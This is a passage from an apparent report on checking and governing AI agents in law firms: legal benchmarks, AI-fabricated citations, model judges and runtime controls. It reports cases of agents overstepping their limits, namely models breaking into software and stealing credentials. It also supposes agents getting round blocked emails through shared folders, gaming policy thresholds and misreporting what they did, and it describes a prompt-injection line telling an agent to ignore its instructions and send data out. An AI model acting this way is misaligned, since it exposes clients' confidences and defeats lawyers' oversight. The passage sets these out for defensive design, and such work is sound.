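Bob Ambrogi of LawNext points out that Harvey is a vendor and that its own team, in consultation with its research partners, decided what good legal work looks like. He does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable. Lawyers can examine the criteria Harvey published for the public tasks, but outsiders cannot examine the criteria for the 120 private tasks used for the scores.

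Because models do the grading, some failures may be the judges' mistakes, and the all-pass rule magnifies them. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of correctly met criteria at random, a perfect draft with 60 criteria would pass about 55% of the time. A judge that is too generous would raise the scores instead. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a separate test with the same all-pass rule, addresses this by comparing its model judge with expert attorneys before scoring. OpenAI reports that 53.8% of Astra for Law's answers on that test passed every check. This higher score does not show that LAB is too strict, because research questions may be easier than producing a complete file of work.

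A failed criterion can also be trivial. LAB's criteria include formatting choices as well as dollar amounts and deadlines, and all of them count equally. So not every draft in the 73% of tasks that the leader failed would have harmed a client. But a draft can meet every criterion and still contain a false statement that no criterion covers, which is presumably why LAB-AA now tests for unsupported claims separately.

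The test also leaves out the client who would normally answer questions about the deal and the lawyer who would correct the draft. Agents that checked and revised their own work did slightly better. The scores show how often an agent's unaided draft is complete, but the error rate in work that reaches clients depends on what lawyers catch afterwards. Because the agent works in a closed folder without internet access, the test assesses only its output, not its actions.

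### Court cases with AI fabrications

The best-known evidence from actual practice is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, typically false citations. The database had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Of these, 1,492 were in the United States, where 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

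The total has roughly tripled since December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712. A running total can only grow, but *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of new cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, tools may have improved, or courts may be writing about the problem less often.

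Neither trend gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Vaquill counted 361 American cases involving lawyers in 2026 up to 12 October. If lawyers had filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in that time, the rate would be about 0.4%, and if they had filed a million, about 0.04%. Either rate would include only the errors that a court noticed and discussed in a decision.

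UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are now old, and they answered research questions rather than carrying out whole tasks.

The database cannot show who makes more mistakes either. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classes 64 of its 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers or their firms, but Lee warns that these shares do not establish comparative rates of error. Readers can also rarely tell whether an agent was involved, because only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers name any AI tool.

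Errors can survive a partial check. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

Nearly all the recorded errors are of this visible kind. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were citations to nonexistent cases, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. A judge can find each of these by looking up what the filing cites. If an agent leaves out the controlling case, the filing may contain nothing false, and the omission would not normally appear in the database. The two missed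 clauses in the acquisition would not appear there either, because the report goes to a client and no court sees it.

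## How can each piece of work be checked before anyone relies on it?

*Output validation* means testing a piece of work against its sources, the instruction and the law before anyone relies on it. For a legal draft, this involves checking that each cited authority exists and is still good law, that quotations match the originals, that the sources support the statements, that the draft follows the instruction, and that nothing is missing. Software can look up citations and compare quotations with little help. Language models can judge whether the sources support the statements and whether the draft follows the instruction, though they make mistakes. Finding what is missing takes a new search of the sources, because the draft doesn't show what it left out.

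### Does the authority exist, and is it still good law?

A program can extract each citation from a draft, look it up in a database of court decisions and compare the case names. This catches invented cases and real citations attached to the wrong case, but does not show whether the case supports the point it is cited for.

A real case may also have lost its authority because a higher court reversed it or a later decision overruled it. Lawyers check this with a citator, a database that records how later decisions treated a case. A citator can flag negative treatment automatically, but a lawyer has to decide whether it matters, since a later court may have rejected one part of a decision and left the rest intact.

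In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested how well AI systems find bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed before 2022, put errors into half of them, and added 300 statements that language models had written about what cases decided. Five models checked 390 of the 1,300 entries as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American decisions. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names.

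Gaps in CourtListener's database caused many false alarms. It returned nothing for 132 correct citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. CourtListener also does not record whether a case is still good law, so an agent that relies on it cannot check this. A firm with a commercial database should do better on both counts, but Liu and colleagues did not test agents with that access.

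Asking a model whether a citation is real is not a useful check if the model can't look the case up. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) reports that even the strongest models scored below 7 out of 100 when they had to retrieve or complete citations from memory.

### Does the quotation match?

Ordinary text-matching software can compare a quotation with its source, provided it has the right text and allows for ellipses, brackets and scanning errors. It will still pass an accurate quotation taken out of context, or one from an outdated draft of a contract if that draft is the file it checks against.

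When Liu and colleagues replaced one or two words in real quotations with synonyms, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of the changes. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, largely because free sources often lack the official page numbers. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

### Does the source support the statement?

A source may not support the sentence that cites it, even when the citation is real and the quotation is exact. In the acquisition, for example, the report might say that a supplier can end its contract on a change of control when the clause only entitles the supplier to be notified.

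Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether AI models can tell if a court decision supports a statement about it. They used 3,396 short statements about decisions of New York's highest court. The decision supported a quarter of the statements, contradicted half and did not address the rest. Seven models read the full decision and labelled each statement. The best model was right 97% of the time, and all but one were right at least 90% of the time.

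The models were better at spotting contradictions than at noticing a lack of support. On average, they accepted as supported 4.3% of the statements the decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it did not address. The weakest model accepted nearly half of the unaddressed statements, and the best accepted 3.7%. The models also had trouble when a statement attributed the majority's holding to a dissent, or the reverse.

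Some of these errors are debatable. One decision cited a section of the traffic law by number only, and the statement correctly described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The benchmark counts "supported" as a wrong answer because the decision does not describe the offence, but many lawyers would accept the statement. The leading model, Gemini 3 Flash, was also used to help build the dataset, which may have given it an advantage.

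This check can run automatically on every sentence that cites a source. A lawyer still needs to read the sources for the most important statements, including some the model accepted.

### Does the draft follow the instruction?

Simple code can check whether the report follows some parts of the instruction, such as covering each of the 400 contracts exactly once and using the right template. A language model can judge less exact requirements, such as whether the report explains the risk in terms the client's board will understand.

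Neither can correct a bad instruction. If the lawyer asks for every clause headed "Change of Control", a report that lists exactly those clauses follows the instruction but misses a contract that deals with change of control only in its definition of "assignment".

A check of structure alone can also miss legal errors. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on German law exam cases and found answers that followed the required method but argued from the wrong legal rules.

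### What does a model judge need?

A *model judge* is a language model that grades or checks another model's work. It receives the work, a rubric (a list of criteria) and evidence to check the work against, and gives a verdict on each criterion. The work passes if the verdicts meet a set threshold.

The judge's criteria should be specific, such as whether the clause quoted for each flagged contract lets the supplier end the contract or refuse consent when the owner changes. A criterion such as "the report is accurate" gives the judge little to apply. Nagl's (2026) review of research up to October 2026, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does more than anything else to bring a judge's grades closer to those of human graders. Nagl also warns that judges tend to favour long answers, vary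 between runs and obey instructions embedded in the work they grade. In a law office, such an instruction could reach the judge through a draft that quotes the other side's document.

The errors a judge can find depend on the evidence it is given. With only the acquisition report, it can assess only whether the report sounds plausible. It needs the 28 flagged contracts to check the flags, and the other 372 as well to look for missed clauses. Even then, it may not rely on the contracts, since Demir and Canbaz found that models sometimes used their general knowledge of the law instead of the decision they were given.

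A percentage threshold can let a serious error through. A report that must meet 95% of 60 criteria passes with 57, even if one of the three failures is omitting the client's most important supplier. A firm can make essential criteria mandatory and apply the percentage only to the rest.

*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes a simple way to test a judge. For each case, the judge also grades the correct solution, the correct solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. If either of the last two gets a good mark, the judge is rewarding text that sounds legal. A firm could do the same with reports from closed matters.

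### How often do model judges agree with lawyers?

Besides *BenGER*, studies comparing model judges with legal experts include *LEXam* (2025), on Swiss law exams; *LexRubric* (2026), on consultation and exam questions; and *AppellateGen* (2026), on appellate judgments written by models. In the table, *r* shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

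| Study | Human grading | Result for the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nagl and colleagues | 45 solutions, three blind reviews each | *r* = 0.76 on marks; κ = 0.60 on pass or fail |
| *LEXam* | 50 answers, three experts | Beat each expert at matching the average of the other two |
| *LexRubric* | Three experts, criterion by criterion | Same verdict on 79.4% of criteria; κ = 0.59 |
| *AppellateGen* | 50 cases, four experts | κ = 0.45 on a categorical prediction; rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 on quality |

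At the rate in *LexRubric*, a judge and a lawyer would disagree on about 12 of 60 criteria. Not all of these disagreements would be the judge's mistakes, because lawyers also differ with one another. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest marks for the same solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

More worryingly, all six judges in *BenGER* did worse on solutions written by models, which are the kind of work a firm using agents needs to check. The main judge matched or beat three of the five blind reviewers at predicting the mark of the expert who had set the task when the solutions were written by people, but none of the reviewers when they were written by models. The study included only 15 model-written solutions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

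LLM judges can also grade too leniently. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the committee that examines candidates for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The model gave higher marks throughout and missed many of the legal weaknesses the committee noted. GPT-4o is now old, so newer models may grade more strictly.

The judges in *BenGER* also had an expert's solution to compare each answer with. Nobody has such a solution for a live acquisition, so agreement rates from exams are weak evidence of whether a judge would notice a missing contract.

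### What if the judges disagree?

A firm can have several models judge a piece of work, but their agreement does not prove that they are right. The four judge models in *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test based on magistrates' work, ranked models in almost the same order. On 15 answers from the Thai bar exam, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that models agreed with each other about 1.5 times as well as the human examiners did. Three answers on a point that the grading rules left open accounted for most of the gap between the two panels. The examiners' disagreement on such a point is useful information, and a firm that relied on a unanimous panel of models would miss it.

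Combining several models' verdicts sometimes helps. *GPBam* cites research on German exam scripts in which three models pooled together agreed more closely with expert marks than the best of the three did alone. Demir and Canbaz also suggest majority voting, but on their results it would have done worse than the best model. At least four of the seven models were wrong on 4.65% of the statements, so a majority would have been right on about 95.3%, compared with 97% for the best model alone. Because weaker models can outvote a better one, sending important disagreements to a lawyer is safer than settling them by vote.

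Lawyers could also compare two drafts directly. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), Nagl reports that when experienced lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality, comparing them in pairs recovered the intended order better than rubric scores did. This helps a firm choose between two drafts or two products, but the better draft may still be too poor to send.

### Does it help when an agent checks its own work?

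Harvey's data suggest that agents do better when they review their drafts. Grupen and colleagues analysed the traces of agents working on Harvey's benchmark and compared their behaviour with the share of tasks they passed in full. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it passed 1.5 percentage points more tasks on average. Running a check after drafting was associated with a gain of 0.8 points, and returning to the source documents with a gain of 0.3. Agents that drafted without later review passed 1.2 points fewer. These differences are sizeable, given that the best model passed only 7.1% of tasks at the time.

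These results are correlations, however, and come from a vendor. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest and also corrected its own work most visibly, so some of the difference may arise because better models check more. To measure the effect of checking, a firm would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a review step.

A revised draft also has to go through the earlier checks again, because a correction can fail, as it did with the fabricated quotations in the Louisiana case.

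### How can anyone find what is missing?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that reviewing a tool's output can never be enough, because the only way to find an error of omission is to redo the work the tool was meant to do.

Checking the work does not always require redoing all of it. Counting the contracts opened would reveal the two unreadable scans. But if a subagent read a contract and misunderstood it, the count would still be correct, and someone would have to search that contract again to find the mistake.

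A random sample would have to be very large. If two of the 372 contracts marked clear contained missed clauses, a lawyer would have to read 289 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is more practical to search all 372 again, and this second search should not start from the first report. If the first subagents looked for headings, the second system could search each contract for anything that happens when the company's shares change hands, and quote the relevant words. A lawyer then reads every contract on which the two searches disagree.

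Firms can also measure how well such searches work. In technology-assisted review, software sorts a fixed set of documents for litigation, and lawyers estimate from samples how many relevant ones it found. Williams argues that these statistics do not apply to AI drafting, because each generated document is unique. But the agent's search of the supplier contracts is much closer to litigation review than to drafting, because the contracts are also a fixed set with a yes-or-no answer for each.

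Legal research is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the relevant authorities. A second researcher, human or AI, can start from the legal question without seeing the draft, and a lawyer can then examine every authority that appears only in the second search. The search should give priority to courts whose decisions bind the court hearing the case. Williams cites a New York judge who said that neglecting binding appellate authority is a major problem in AI-generated filings.

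### How much does a second checker help?

Suppose the system has a 5% chance of missing each of the 30 clauses, independently of the others. It will miss 1.5 clauses on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

If a second checker catches 80% of the misses, the chance of missing a given clause falls from 5% to 1%. The final report still has a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of lacking at least one of the 30 clauses.

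That 80% may be too high if the two systems tend to miss the same clauses. Suppose half of the first system's misses are clauses hidden in definitions, and the second system can't recognise those either. If it catches 80% of the other half, it catches only 40% of all misses. Each clause then has a 3% chance of being missed by both systems, and the chance of missing at least one of 30 clauses is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%.

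These figures are illustrative, but models do tend to make the same mistakes. In Demir and Canbaz's test, 290 statements were each mislabelled by at least three of the seven models. Independent errors at the same overall rates would have produced only about 50 such statements. All seven models were wrong on eight statements, which would almost never happen even once if their errors were independent. A few of these statements may have debatable labels, like the traffic offence.

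A second model from another supplier therefore does not guarantee an independent check. The firm should also change the search method and keep the first system's conclusions out of the second system's instructions. It can then use past deals to measure how many of the clauses missed by the first system the second one catches, because a system that finds 95% of all clauses may still find few of those.

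### What do false alarms cost?

A checker can catch more errors by flagging more passages, but a lawyer then has to read them all. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker finds, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are real errors. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had a recall of 84.4% and a precision of 40.8%, so most of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Opus 4.8, had a precision of 76.1% but found only 62.8% of the errors.

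About a quarter of the citations in the dataset were wrong. Real briefs probably contain fewer errors, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. If the test entries had the same mix as the dataset, GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly 40% of correct citations and Claude Code about 6%. At those rates, in a brief with 50 citations, two of them wrong, GPT-5 would raise about 19 false alarms and usually find both errors. Claude Code would raise about three false alarms but would more often miss an error. For a court filing in California, the new statute will require the lawyer to verify all 50 citations, so the flags can only show which citations to check most carefully.

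Some false alarms are worth accepting when checking the contracts. If the second search wrongly flags 5% of the contracts that really are clear, the lawyer has about 20 to read, including one or both of the contracts with missed clauses. At ten minutes each, this takes a little over three hours, compared with 62 hours for all 372. If the search wrongly flags 30%, the lawyer has more than 110 to read, which takes about 19 hours.

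## How can an agent's actions be limited while it works?

A firm can limit an agent's actions by giving it few permissions, checking each proposed action against rules before it takes effect, and requiring a lawyer's approval for anything that is hard to reverse. A lawyer can correct a wrong draft, but once an agent has emailed it to opposing counsel, the firm can only ask them to delete it. To correct a filed document, the lawyer usually has to file another one or ask the court. A change to the firm's own records is less serious, as long as someone notices it and the firm has kept the old version.

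Such mistakes have already happened outside law firms. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 incident in which a start-up's agent inadvertently disclosed confidential information about a prospective acquisition.

### Seven controls on one email

Suppose the orchestrator has finished its report on the 400 supplier contracts and proposes to email it to the client. The firm can apply seven controls in this order: identity, permission, path policy, release gate, execution, record, and stop or undo.

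The firm's systems first need to identify the agent. If it uses an associate's login, the email log will record only that the associate sent the report. Kaptein and colleagues suggest registering each agent with an owner, a purpose, a list of tools and a hash (a short code computed from the agent's definition). If the hash has changed when a task starts, the agent cannot run until someone registers the new version. This check detects an edited prompt but may miss a new model that the supplier supplies under the same name.

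Permissions determine which folders and tools the agent can use. An opinion piece in Legal Reader, by a writer who advises organisations on adopting AI, proposes an "authority budget" for each engagement. Under this budget, a retrieval assistant could read designated folders and draft an internal summary, but would need separate approval to send messages, change access rights or billing entries, or file anything. Its credentials would expire when the task ended, and any service it delegated to would get no more authority than the task allowed.

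A *path policy* then allows, blocks or escalates the email based on the steps that came before it. If the email passes, it waits at a *release gate* until a named person approves it. The approval should cover only one version of the report and one list of recipients, because otherwise the agent could add an attachment after the lawyer has approved the email.

After approval, the email tool sends the message. That tool should hold the mail password so that the agent has no other way to send anything. The firm's systems record what happened, and if something has gone wrong, a person stops the agent and reverses what they still can.

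### How does a path policy reach a decision?

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that a proposed action would violate the policy. A is the agent's identity, P is the path so far, s is the proposed action, and Σ is the state of the organisation, such as which agents have opened which clients' data. Ordinary access control uses only A and the type of action.

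Several policies usually apply to one action. The paper combines their results into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

The software gives each action a score, which is the probability that it violates at least one policy. The firm sets thresholds that turn the score into a decision. With illustrative thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, the software would allow an action that scored below 0.3, block one above 0.9, and pause to ask a lawyer about anything in between. Instead of asking a lawyer, it can give the agent a hint about how to comply and let it try again.

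The formula gives a true probability only if the policies' violations are independent. If two policies flag the same confidential memo, the formula counts it twice. Many small scores can also produce a large combined score. If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 0.64, and a lawyer would have to review an action that scored low on every policy. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend only logging the results of new policies at first.

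The individual scores are also not yet real probabilities. One of the paper's example scores rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum, so an agent on step 160 of a permitted 200 would score 0.8 even if it had done nothing wrong. Calibrating the scores would require labelling the actual violations in many traces, and according to the paper, not enough of this data exists. In the product made by Kyvvu, the vendor behind the paper, the scores only indicate severity. The lack of calibration may matter little to a law firm, because many of its rules depend on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a lawyer has approved an email.

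Kaptein and colleagues let each organisation set its own thresholds. They propose that the organisation maximise useful work while keeping the expected number of violations within a budget. A law firm could hardly defend a budget that allowed for leaks of clients' secrets, so it would do better to give such breaches a score of 1 and keep graduated scores for lesser risks.

These limits work only if the software checks an action before it happens. If a supplier gives the firm only logs, the firm can detect a wrong email but can't prevent it. The firm also has to decide what happens when the policy software fails. Kaptein and colleagues argue that agents should then stop, at least where regulation requires the controls.

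### A document from another client's matter

Suppose the firm also advises one of the 400 suppliers on an unrelated loan. The orchestrator searches the document system for the supplier's name, looking for amendments to its contract, and opens a memo from the loan file that shows the supplier is close to insolvency. The orchestrator then proposes to email its report to the buyer. Its permissions cover both the search and the email, but if the report hints at the insolvency, sending it would breach the firm's duty of confidentiality to the supplier.

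With a path policy, the firm's software records in a shared ledger that this agent has opened the supplier's confidential material. When the agent proposes the email, the software finds that the recipient is on the other side of a barrier between the two matters, so the barrier policy returns 1. That makes the combined score 1 whatever the other policies return, and the software blocks the email.

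If the firm has recorded no formal barrier, a graduated policy could still apply. In one example from Kaptein and colleagues, the score for an external email is the sensitivity rating of the most confidential item the agent has accessed, divided by the highest possible rating. If that item were a memo rated 3 out of 4, the email would score 0.75. With the thresholds above and no other policy involved, the software would ask a lawyer.

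The check can also come too late. Kyvvu's ledger does not update instantly for every agent, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents run at once. If 20 subagents were running, one could pass on information from the memo before the ledger showed that any of them had opened it.

The firm also needs to know whether anything from the memo reached the report, but even an accurate ledger shows only that the agent opened the memo. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a plain log of actions cannot show this. The record needs labels that identify the memo as the supplier's confidential information and the recipient as someone outside that matter, and a link showing whether the email's content derives from the memo. The argument is theoretical. Janssen has planned an experiment but reports no results. He also accepts that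 summarising can destroy the link, which is a serious limitation here because the report is itself a summary.

The cautious solution is to assume that everything the agent has seen may have influenced what it does next. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) track influence in roughly this way in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In the acquisition, an agent that had opened the memo could no longer email anything to the buyer, even if its report was harmless. The firm could have a new agent rebuild the report from the supplier contracts alone. A lawyer who releases the original report instead needs to know that the agent read the memo, because the report may look normal.

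Permissions would have prevented the problem more simply. A search limited to the acquisition's own folders would not have returned the memo.

### Are written instructions enough?

A firm could instead instruct the agent never to use one client's information for another. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, Wu and Gong (2026) of the software company Atlassian tested how well such instructions work. They gave five models 120 office tasks, half of which would break a company policy if the agent simply did as the user asked. In one task, an agent reads a document meant for business partners and a confidential financial report, then emails a summary of both to an outside partner.

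The agents broke policy in 304 of 600 runs without rules, and in 139 with general rules in their instructions. The effect of these rules varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke policy in 25% of the risky tasks, and GPT-5.4 nano in 85%.

Wu and Gong then applied separate enforcement software, called Sentinel, to the records of the runs without rules. It would have blocked 267 of the 304 violations, along with five harmless runs. A simpler filter that checked only for sensitive words and figures caught about 40% of violations.

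This comparison favours enforcement because Sentinel had complete data on every contact and document, while the agents had the rules but not the facts needed to apply them. An agent cannot keep HR documents from engineers if nothing marks them as HR documents. The test therefore shows the value of good records at least as much as that of enforcement, and a firm with poorly labelled documents should expect less from such software. Wu and Gong also designed the tasks as well as Sentinel, and told the agents to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions.

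Instructions can also fail because a document the agent reads may contain instructions of its own. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a supplier's document includes a line telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send internal data to an outside address. Any of the 400 contracts could contain such a line. Their software, FORGE, checks actions outside the model, so it still works if the model follows the line.

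One of FORGE's sample rules blocks any message that goes to an outsider, depends on an untrusted document and contains sensitive information. In a law firm, this rule would block much ordinary work. It would block the acquisition report, for example, which goes to a client, depends on contracts written by outsiders and is confidential. The firm would need an exception for messages that a lawyer has approved.

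### Permissions, prohibitions and duties

Many professional rules do more than allow or forbid an action. For example, a lawyer may be allowed to share a document with an expert only if someone records the disclosure. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy language for such rules ("deontic" means concerned with duty and permission). The language has permissions, prohibitions, obligations that arise once an action is permitted, and dispensations that waive an obligation. Separate priority rules determine which rule prevails when two conflict.

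In the acquisition, one rule could prohibit agents from sending one client's documents to another. A higher-priority rule could permit it if the first client had consented in writing. An agent that used this permission would then be obliged to save a copy of the consent and the email in both matter files. The software blocks any action that no rule permits, and any action for which a check fails or times out.

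Software can fully enforce the prohibition if every action passes through it. It cannot guarantee that the obligation is met, because an agent or a person still has to save the copies, but it can record the duty, track the deadline and alert someone if the deadline passes. If a missing record would itself be a breach, saving the copies before sending the email is safer.

The only evidence for this approach concerns its speed. Joshi and colleagues built a prototype that made each decision in under 10 milliseconds on a single computer. They simulated the credential checks and did not test how many violations the system prevents.

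Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested MI9, a broader framework developed at the bank Barclays. Besides permissions, MI9 has rules about the order and timing of events. One rule treats a bank transfer as a violation unless a manager approves it within 60 seconds. In 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts while they were under way. The blocking rate matters more for an email that nobody can recall.

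Neither figure is strong evidence about real agents, because Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, produced the logs and graded the results. Wang and colleagues say that the framework still needs testing in live use, and that it depends on how much of an agent's activity the firm's systems can observe.

MI9 may also miss a violation if events reach the software too far out of order, because Wang and colleagues consider it worse to halt legitimate work by mistake. A bank may prefer this for routine processes, but a law firm should accept the delay from a mistaken halt when an email might contain another client's secrets.

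### Which actions need a lawyer's approval?

If a lawyer had to approve every step, the agent would save little time. National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026), an article by the legal software vendor Filevine, sorts tasks into three tiers. Agents may handle green tasks on their own, such as routing new enquiries, organising documents and scheduling. For yellow tasks, such as research memos and demand letters, the agent proposes and a lawyer decides. Agents may not act autonomously on red tasks, such as final settlement negotiations and court appearances. Filevine also recommends a "Review & Release Gate", under which no agent may email a client, opposing counsel or a court until a person clicks to release the message.

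Tiers are easy to explain to staff, but one task can contain actions with very different risks. An agent given the seemingly harmless task of organising documents could move a privileged memo into a folder that the other side's lawyers can open. Assigning tiers to individual actions would avoid this. The following table shows one possible scheme for the acquisition.

| Action | Can the firm undo it? | Possible control |
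|---|---|---|
| Read a supplier contract | Nothing to undo, but later actions may spread its contents | Allow within the matter |
| Save a draft of the report | Yes | Allow and keep earlier versions |
| Change who can open a document | Yes, but someone may already have read it | Ask a lawyer |
| Email the report to the client | No | A lawyer releases each message |
| File a document in court | Rarely without involving the court | Give the agent no access to the filing system |

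The last row also fits California's guidance, which forbids autonomous filing. Commentary published by Mondaq in May 2026 similarly recommends that companies in general set stop points for actions that are hard to undo, involve sensitive information or create meaningful financial exposure.

MI9 assigns tiers to agents instead. Its index scores an agent from 0 to 3 on each of 12 capabilities, covering autonomy, ability to adapt and continuity over time. The average, scaled from 0 to 1, places the agent in one of four tiers. The tier helps a firm decide how closely to monitor an agent, but not which actions to allow. An agent that sends one email at a time and remembers nothing would score low, but could still send a privileged report to the wrong person.

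Tiers can also loosen without a deliberate decision. Joshi and colleagues describe "authority creep" in financial services, where organisations gradually relaxed approval requirements until an agent had high-risk powers but only the controls designed for a cautious pilot. They suggest setting the limit on an agent's autonomy in the policy software, so that raising it requires an authorised, recorded change. In a law firm, a partner who wanted to stop approving routine client emails would then have to record that change.

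### Who should record what the agent did?

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. It may report that it sent the final version when it attached an earlier one. The article in Legal Reader proposes that the system receiving the action issue an "action receipt". When an agent sends an email, the receipt would come from the mail system, and when it changes a document's permissions, from the document system. The receipt would identify:

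- the matter, the agent, the tool and the person who authorised the action
- the data the agent accessed and the change it proposed
- the permission it used and when that permission expired
- any approval, the final result and the time
- any tasks that the system cancelled when the authorisation ended.

This is a sound principle, but no single system has all of this information. A mail server can confirm the recipients and attachments, but it normally has no record of which contracts the agent read or which partner approved the report. To combine the systems' records later, the firm would have to attach a reference number to the task and pass it from system to system. A court's filing portal or another firm's mail server may not accept such a number.

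Protecting the receipt against tampering does not fill these gaps. Janssen points out that a provably unaltered log can still fail to show whether information crossed a barrier.

The records also need protection, because they may contain the same secrets as the documents. Someone on the acquisition team who opened the full trace could read the passage from the supplier's loan memo. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the facts about each decision, such as the action, the rule and the outcome, separate from the content. Auditors could see the facts, while only people investigating an incident could open the content.

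### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Closing the chat window may not stop an agent. In a hypothetical from Legal Reader, an associate asks an agent to gather correspondence for a motion. The agent puts a document that mentions two clients' matters into a shared folder and schedules a notice to outside counsel. The associate closes the session, but the account that sends the notice stays active, and the wrong file goes out later.

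The article suggests a simple test of whether withdrawing an agent's permission stops its pending tasks. On a test matter, the firm gives the agent several harmless tasks to carry out later, withdraws its permission and then tries to run each one. If any of them still works, some system is accepting an old credential. The commentary on Mondaq likewise recommends a tested ability to pause an agent and revoke its credentials. Testing matters because a firm could otherwise rely on a stop button that doesn't stop pending emails.

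Stopping an agent completely may leave a set of documents half updated, so MI9 has four levels of containment. Staff can monitor the agent more closely and add human checkpoints, let it finish its current task without starting new plans, take away particular tools, or move it to an isolated environment where its tools return simulated responses. For the agent that opened the loan memo, taking away the email tool would probably be enough at first. The agent could keep reading supplier contracts while a lawyer worked out what had happened.

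To undo an agent's action, the firm can restore a document or an access setting from an earlier version, but it also needs to find out who opened the document in the meantime. If the agent has sent an email, the lawyer has to deal with the recipient and perhaps inform the client.

### What if an agent bends the rules to finish a task?

Controls work less well if an agent looks for a way around them. A guest post in Legal Futures argues that developers of general-purpose models have not made following rules a priority in training, and asks whether recent incidents hold lessons for legal practice. Law Gazette's *Do solicitors need a new type of insurance* says the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into third-party software and emailed people to steal their credentials.

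These incidents came from cybersecurity testing, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent reviewing contracts would break a rule. In a law firm, smaller shortcuts seem more likely. Suppose the client wants the report tonight, the partner who must release it is on a plane, and the email tool blocks it. An agent trying to finish the task might put the report in a shared folder that the client can open, without breaking any rule about email. The firm's rule should therefore be that nothing leaves the matter without approval, whatever the route. The firm should also make sure someone is alerted when an agent tries several ways of doing something that the software has blocked.

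Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan their steps to stay below the thresholds. They considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of March 2026, but fragile for agents that have long-term memory and can see their own policy scores. The later incidents make the assumption harder to rely on. A firm can at least hide the scores from the agent, although the agent may still learn where the limits are from hints that help it comply.

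Enforcement from outside the agent covers only the routes someone anticipated. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that agents in high-stakes settings should be designed to obey core legal requirements, and to be loyal to the people they serve only within the bounds of the law. Such an agent might refuse to use a route the firm had forgotten to block. But it could respect the barrier between the buyer and the supplier only if it had the information that the firm acts for both.

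## How are subagents supervised?

A law firm supervises subagents by controlling what the orchestrator gives them, checking what they return, and keeping a record that ties each of them to a responsible lawyer. The lawyer usually sees only the initial instruction and the finished work, so mistakes made in between are easy to miss. In the acquisition, 20 subagents read the supplier contracts, and the lawyer may never see what they wrote to the orchestrator.

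### What happens when one agent delegates to another?

The orchestrator writes an assignment, passes on context and permissions, receives a result and merges it with the other results. Something can go wrong at each step.

An assignment such as "check these contracts for problems" leaves the subagent to decide what counts as a problem. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of language models as orchestrators, asks for tasks that are "concrete, bounded, and actionable" and treats vague roles such as "help me think" as a fault.

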